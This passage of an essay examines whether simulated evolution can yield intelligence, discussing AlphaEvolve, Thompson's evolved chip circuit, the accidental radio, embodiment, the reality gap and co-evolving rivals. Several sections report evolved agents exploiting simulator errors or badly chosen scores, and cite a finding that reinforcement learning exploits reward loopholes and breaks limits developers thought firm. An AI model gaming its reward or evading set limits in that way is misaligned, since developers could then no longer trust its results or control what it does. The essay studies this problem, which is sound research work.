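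Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the measure of fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine are breeder scenarios, and Tierra is a small ecosystem. The recent successes are therefore limited evidence about the stall. They show that a language model can supply much better variation once people have set a problem, but not that a world of programs will keep producing problems of its own. The systems OMNI and OMNI-EPIC address this by using a language model to judge which new tasks are interesting. Clune couldn't settle what a generator of challenges should be rewarded for, and this is one answer. But the model's standard for what is interesting comes from people.

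### New ideas or human knowledge recombined

AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method was new, so the system did more than repeat an answer from its training data. But many of the changes that led to it were familiar techniques, such as adding noise and switching to another standard variant of gradient descent. New results often come from combining familiar parts, in human research as well as in evolution. Whether this is a shortcut to what evolution does depends on how much of the progress came from selection and how much from what the model had already learned from human text.

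The most straightforward way to test whether selection helps is to remove it. The experimenter gives the same model the same number of attempts, but with no parent programs in the prompt. If the results are as good, the population added nothing. Pelleriti and colleagues cite work by Gideoni and others in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems, so we shouldn't assume that selection is responsible for good results. Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 steps at which a run had set a new record and gave a model each step's original prompt ten times. The model almost never wrote the same program, but its new programs typically reached 76 percent of the original score. Those prompts contained the run's earlier programs, so this result doesn't separate the model's knowledge from what selection had accumulated, but repeating the test without those programs would.

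Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did better with stronger models when the rest of the system stayed the same. Its predecessor, FunSearch, used small models and needed millions of suggestions, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands. The two systems differ in other ways, but knowledge in the model seems to have replaced a lot of trial and error.

The most convincing test would restrict what the model could have read. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1969 and see whether it found Strassen's method with an evaluator's help. Success would show that selection can take a model beyond the knowledge it started with, particularly if the same model failed without selection. Failure would be harder to interpret, because less text survives from before 1969 and very little of it is computer code.

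## What is lost when the physics is left out

A program gives the same result on any computer that can run it, because engineers design chips so that small differences in temperature, voltage and manufacture don't affect the output. Tierra and AlphaEvolve both rely on this. A few experiments have instead let artificial evolution use any physical property of the hardware.

### A circuit that used more than its wiring

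In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used selection to design a circuit on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can change at any time. Thompson used a ten-by-ten corner of the grid, and a genome of 1,800 bits specified what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours.

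The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by holding its output at five volts for one and zero for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock or a few extra components, but Thompson supplied neither. A signal crosses a cell in under five nanoseconds, and one cycle of the lower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long.

A genetic algorithm kept a population of 50 circuits. The computer configured the chip as each circuit, played it ten half-second tones at two frequencies, and scored it by how much its average output differed between the frequencies. Earlier experiments had failed with a score that recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, presumably because small improvements did not raise the score. With the graded score, the last visible errors disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped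 at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

Thompson then fixed the cells' outputs at constant values, one after another, to find which ones the circuit needed. The circuit worked with only 32 of them. But some cells with no connected path to the output mattered too, and fixing one of them ruined the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. Later tests suggested that they slightly altered the timing of signals passing next to them. The circuit didn't work in simulation or when engineers rebuilt it from separate chips, and nobody fully explained how it measured time.

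The circuit was less fragile than people often claim. Thompson reported that it worked perfectly over the whole 10-degree range that the population had been exposed to, not only at the laboratory's particular temperature, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) write in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Outside that range, at 43 °C and at 23.5 °C, the output briefly flickered to the wrong voltage. When he moved the final population to another part of the chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 percent, but another member of the population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored full performance. The circuit also did worse on other chips of the same model.

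Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter reported a more extreme case, on a newer type of chip, in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021). They evolved an oscillator, a circuit that produces regular pulses, and copied it to three other chips of the same model. Two produced nothing, and the third pulsed at a completely different rate. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. However, the evolved oscillator was unsteady from the start, and even a simple oscillator they designed by hand ran almost 6 percent faster on one chip than on another. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reports a successful repeat of Thompson's tone experiment on the newer type of chip.

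### The oscillator that became a radio

Paul Layzell also tried to evolve an oscillator, with a target of 25,000 cycles per second. Engineers usually set the frequency of such a circuit with a capacitor, which takes a known time to discharge. Layzell supplied only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them. Randomly connected transistors hardly ever oscillate, so to get the search started he also rewarded circuits for producing a strong output signal, even if it was just noise.

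Bird and Layzell report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily, apparently by amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high resistance that such a receiver needs. Each test lasted only two thousandths of a second, and the radio signal was steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

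Some other circuits worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because current flowed through it to the ground. Others stopped working when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The researchers also simulated an evolved oscillator, including all the stray capacitance they expected in the real one, but the simulation didn't oscillate.

Bird and Layzell compare the radio to the mammalian ear. The sound-carrying bones of the middle ear descend from jaw bones, which descend from gill supports in fish. In both cases, a part that was there for another reason began to respond to a new kind of signal. Bird and Layzell know of only one earlier device that built its own sensor. In 1958 the cyberneticist Gordon Pask passed current through a dish of iron salts, and metal threads grew between the electrodes. He supplied more current when the threads responded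 usefully, which trained the dish in about half a day to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

The radio is a good example of how a new sense could begin, but also of a badly chosen score. Layzell wanted an oscillator, and a receiver would have been useless to him in a room without computers.

### Selection for errors in the simulator

Simulated worlds have side effects too, but these come from mistakes and approximations in the program. Lehman and colleagues collected many examples from the researchers involved.

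Karl Sims's simulator calculated the movement of his virtual creatures in small time steps, and its errors built up when body parts moved quickly. Some creatures evolved to twitch small parts of their bodies, and the errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds. A later simulator for soft robots used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots with only a few cells evolved, and they sank slightly into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed them out again, so they vibrated across the ground.

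In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller that would brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied forces so large that the number overflowed and the computer recorded it as zero, which looked like a very gentle landing.

Selection favored these creatures and controllers, like the radio, because they scored well. But the radio picked up real waves, whereas Sims's twitching swimmers would get nowhere in real water. A simulator therefore has to be accurate wherever an error would raise the score. Its designers seldom know in advance where that is, so they usually watch what evolves and then correct the program.

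This also happens outside artificial evolution. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, and reports that reinforcement learning is especially prone to exploiting loopholes in the reward and breaking limits that developers thought were firm.

### Side effects and new senses

A model of evolution leaves out much more than stray radio waves. A missing detail matters for intelligence if including it would help the simulated creatures learn faster or solve more kinds of problems. An engineer can leave out details that would only make the creatures more like animals.

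Unplanned physical effects gave animals the raw material for new senses. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation can't supply such effects in practice, because its programmers have to decide in advance which stimuli affect which parts of a creature, and they leave out whatever seems irrelevant. For example, almost no one simulating ten transistors would include radio waves from the next desk. Taylor (2003), in *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems*, describes the same limit in most artificial worlds and suggests making the division between organism and environment less rigid. A simulation built from basic physics wouldn't have this limit, but it would take an enormous amount of computation.

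This would be a serious loss if new senses made animals more intelligent. Van Dijk and Polani, in *Informational drives for sensor evolution*, mention a hypothesis that the evolution of sensors drove cognitive development. But an engineer can give a creature a camera and a microphone, and add new senses later. A program can sometimes make up for a missing sense, too. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated organisms that had to follow a trail of food but couldn't detect where it ended. The researchers expected even the best ones to take one step too many, but one evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end.

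The loss would be harder to make up for if brains compute with side effects, as Thompson's circuit did. Neurons do slightly influence their neighbours through electric fields, without synapses. Nobody has shown that intelligence depends on this, and there is some reason to doubt that it depends on very delicate effects. Thompson proposed making his circuits sturdier by testing each one on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages. Natural selection does something similar, because the same genes have to work in many bodies, no two of which are quite alike. A brain design that needed one exact arrangement of molecules would rarely survive. Artificial neural networks also recognize images and write fluent text on chips that suppress such effects. The exact physics of neurons therefore probably matters more for copying an animal faithfully than for producing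 intelligence.

### Bodies and growth

A body affects which behaviours are easy to find. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici built robots with two wheels and two light sensors. In the textbook design for reaching a light, each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, so the robot drives straight towards the light, making small corrections. Many of the evolved robots spun towards the light instead. According to Lehman and colleagues, far more genomes produce spinning than produce the textbook behaviour, which requires a delicate balance. Spinning also worked at higher speeds and was less affected by differences between the robots, and the spinning robots got stuck in corners less often.

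Bodies can make learning faster as well. In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021), Agrim Gupta and colleagues at Stanford simulated creatures that inherited their bodies but had to learn to control them from scratch. Selection favored the creatures that performed best after learning. Later generations learned the same skill sooner, even though selection did not reward learning speed. Their bodies tended to be more stable and to use less energy. On new tasks, creatures whose bodies had evolved in hilly worlds, or in worlds where they also had to move an object, generally learned better than those whose bodies had evolved on flat ground.

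This is good evidence that a body can do some of the work people usually credit to a brain. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because the tasks mostly involved moving around and pushing things, and learning to do those sooner doesn't necessarily mean learning to reason sooner.

Development also seems to help. In 2011 the roboticist Josh Bongard evolved simulated robots that started life without legs, like eels, and grew legs as they moved. Later generations spent less time without legs, until they had them from the start. These populations evolved the ability to walk sooner than populations that had always had legs, and their gaits were more robust. Growth probably helped by giving selection an easier problem first.

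Models can restore much of this. Simulated bodies are common, and Zador and his colleagues have shown that a small artificial genome can specify a much larger network. A model can have a compact genome or a graded start without reproducing the chemistry of an embryo. Language models can do a great deal without bodies, so a body evidently isn't necessary for every intellectual skill, although the people who wrote their training text had bodies.

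### From the simulator to the robot

Behaviour learned in a simulator often fails on real machines, as it should if simplified physics left out something that skilled movement needs. But engineers have found several ways to overcome this difference between simulated and real behaviour, which they call the reality gap.

One way to work around the physics a simulator leaves out is to use the simulator only for suggestions. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues used this approach to prepare a six-legged robot for injuries. In simulation, a quality-diversity algorithm collected the fastest gait for each pattern of foot contacts. For the pattern in which no feet touch the ground, it found a gait in which the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. When the real robot broke a leg, it tried a few of the gaits, used the results to predict which others would work, and was walking again in under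 two minutes.

Another method is to vary the simulator during training, so that no policy (the rule a robot uses to choose its actions) can depend on one exact value for friction or weight. This closely resembles Thompson's plan to use ten different chips. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand this way to solve a Rubik's cube. It succeeded in 60 percent of attempts when the solution took 15 turns, but in only 20 percent for the hardest scrambles. OpenAI didn't need a perfect simulation of the hand, but the failures show that variation wasn't a complete substitute for accuracy.

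Engineers can also correct the simulator with measurements. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich trained a racing drone called Swift in simulation, and used a small amount of data from real flights to model the simulator's errors. They reported in 2023 that Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift could fail if its surroundings looked very different from those in its training, whereas human pilots cope with changes in lighting.

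Dharna and colleagues also mention a DeepMind controller that learned in a simulator to control the plasma in a real fusion reactor. These successes are strong evidence that skills learned with imperfect physics can carry over into the real world. But in each case engineers had chosen the task and knew roughly which physical quantities mattered. The designers of a simulation meant to produce intelligence from scratch wouldn't know which quantities mattered, and an error that is harmless in a drone race might favor useless traits over millions of generations.

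### Rivals

Animals evolve among predators, prey, parasites and competitors that are also evolving, so a problem one species has solved can become difficult again. Many biologists think this pressure, especially from members of the same species, contributed to primate intelligence.

Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved robots that had to find food and avoid poison. Both were red lights that the robots could tell apart only at close range, and each robot could also turn on a blue light. In some experiments, robots came to treat blue as a sign of food, and their competitors then evolved to show blue at the poison. Other robots still lit up when they found food, but drove behind it, where the others could not see them.

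Leaving rivals out of a model would be a real loss for intelligence, but they are easy to restore in software, and a program can learn a great deal by competing against them. Dharna and colleagues relay an account by DeepMind's David Silver of how AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing itself for 40 days. It rediscovered the standard corner patterns that people had refined over centuries, then abandoned some of them for better ones, which top players now study. The variety of rivals in an ecosystem is much harder to restore.

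### Energy

A human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight and uses about 20 percent of its energy at rest. In nature this energy demand mostly held intelligence back, since a bigger brain had to help the animal get enough extra food to fuel it. A program that leaves out energy therefore removes an obstacle to the evolution of intelligence.

But when every part uses up resources, evolution also favors simple designs. In 2013 Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved networks to recognize patterns on the left and right sides of a small artificial retina. When each connection carried a small penalty, the networks tended to divide into separate modules, often one for each side. They also adapted faster to new problems than networks selected for performance alone. Separate modules are useful because evolution can change one without damaging the others.

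An engineer can get this benefit without simulating metabolism, by lowering a network's score slightly for each connection. But she does have to define the penalty carefully. Lehman and colleagues describe a system that evolved repairs to faulty software under a limit on processor time, where some programs met the limit by sleeping indefinitely.

### Surroundings that organisms change

Organisms also change the environment that selects them. Bacteria added oxygen to the air, without which animals couldn't have evolved, and beavers live in ponds they made themselves. People have changed their environment the most, so a child grows up among tools, buildings and books and has to learn skills that no earlier environment required. But in most simulations, the creatures move through a landscape that someone else supplies. Even in POET, the obstacle courses are altered by the program rather than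 by the robots.

OpenAI tested a simple alternative in 2019 with games of hide-and-seek. The agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and they were rewarded only for hiding or for finding the hiders. After many millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers learned to climb in with ramps, so the hiders began locking the ramps away. The seekers then found a flaw in the simulated physics that let them ride on top of a box, and the hiders responded by locking up every box. Each side's changes to the room gave the other side a new problem, whereas worlds like Tierra did not keep producing new problems for long.

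The sequence ended after six stages. The room held only a few objects, and each game began with them in new places, so no agent ever inherited a shelter. People inherit what earlier people built and wrote, so this is probably the omission that matters most for human-level intelligence. Letting agents inherit things may not require detailed physics. A simulation could let them leave tools and records for their successors, though nobody has shown that this would be enough to keep producing new problems.
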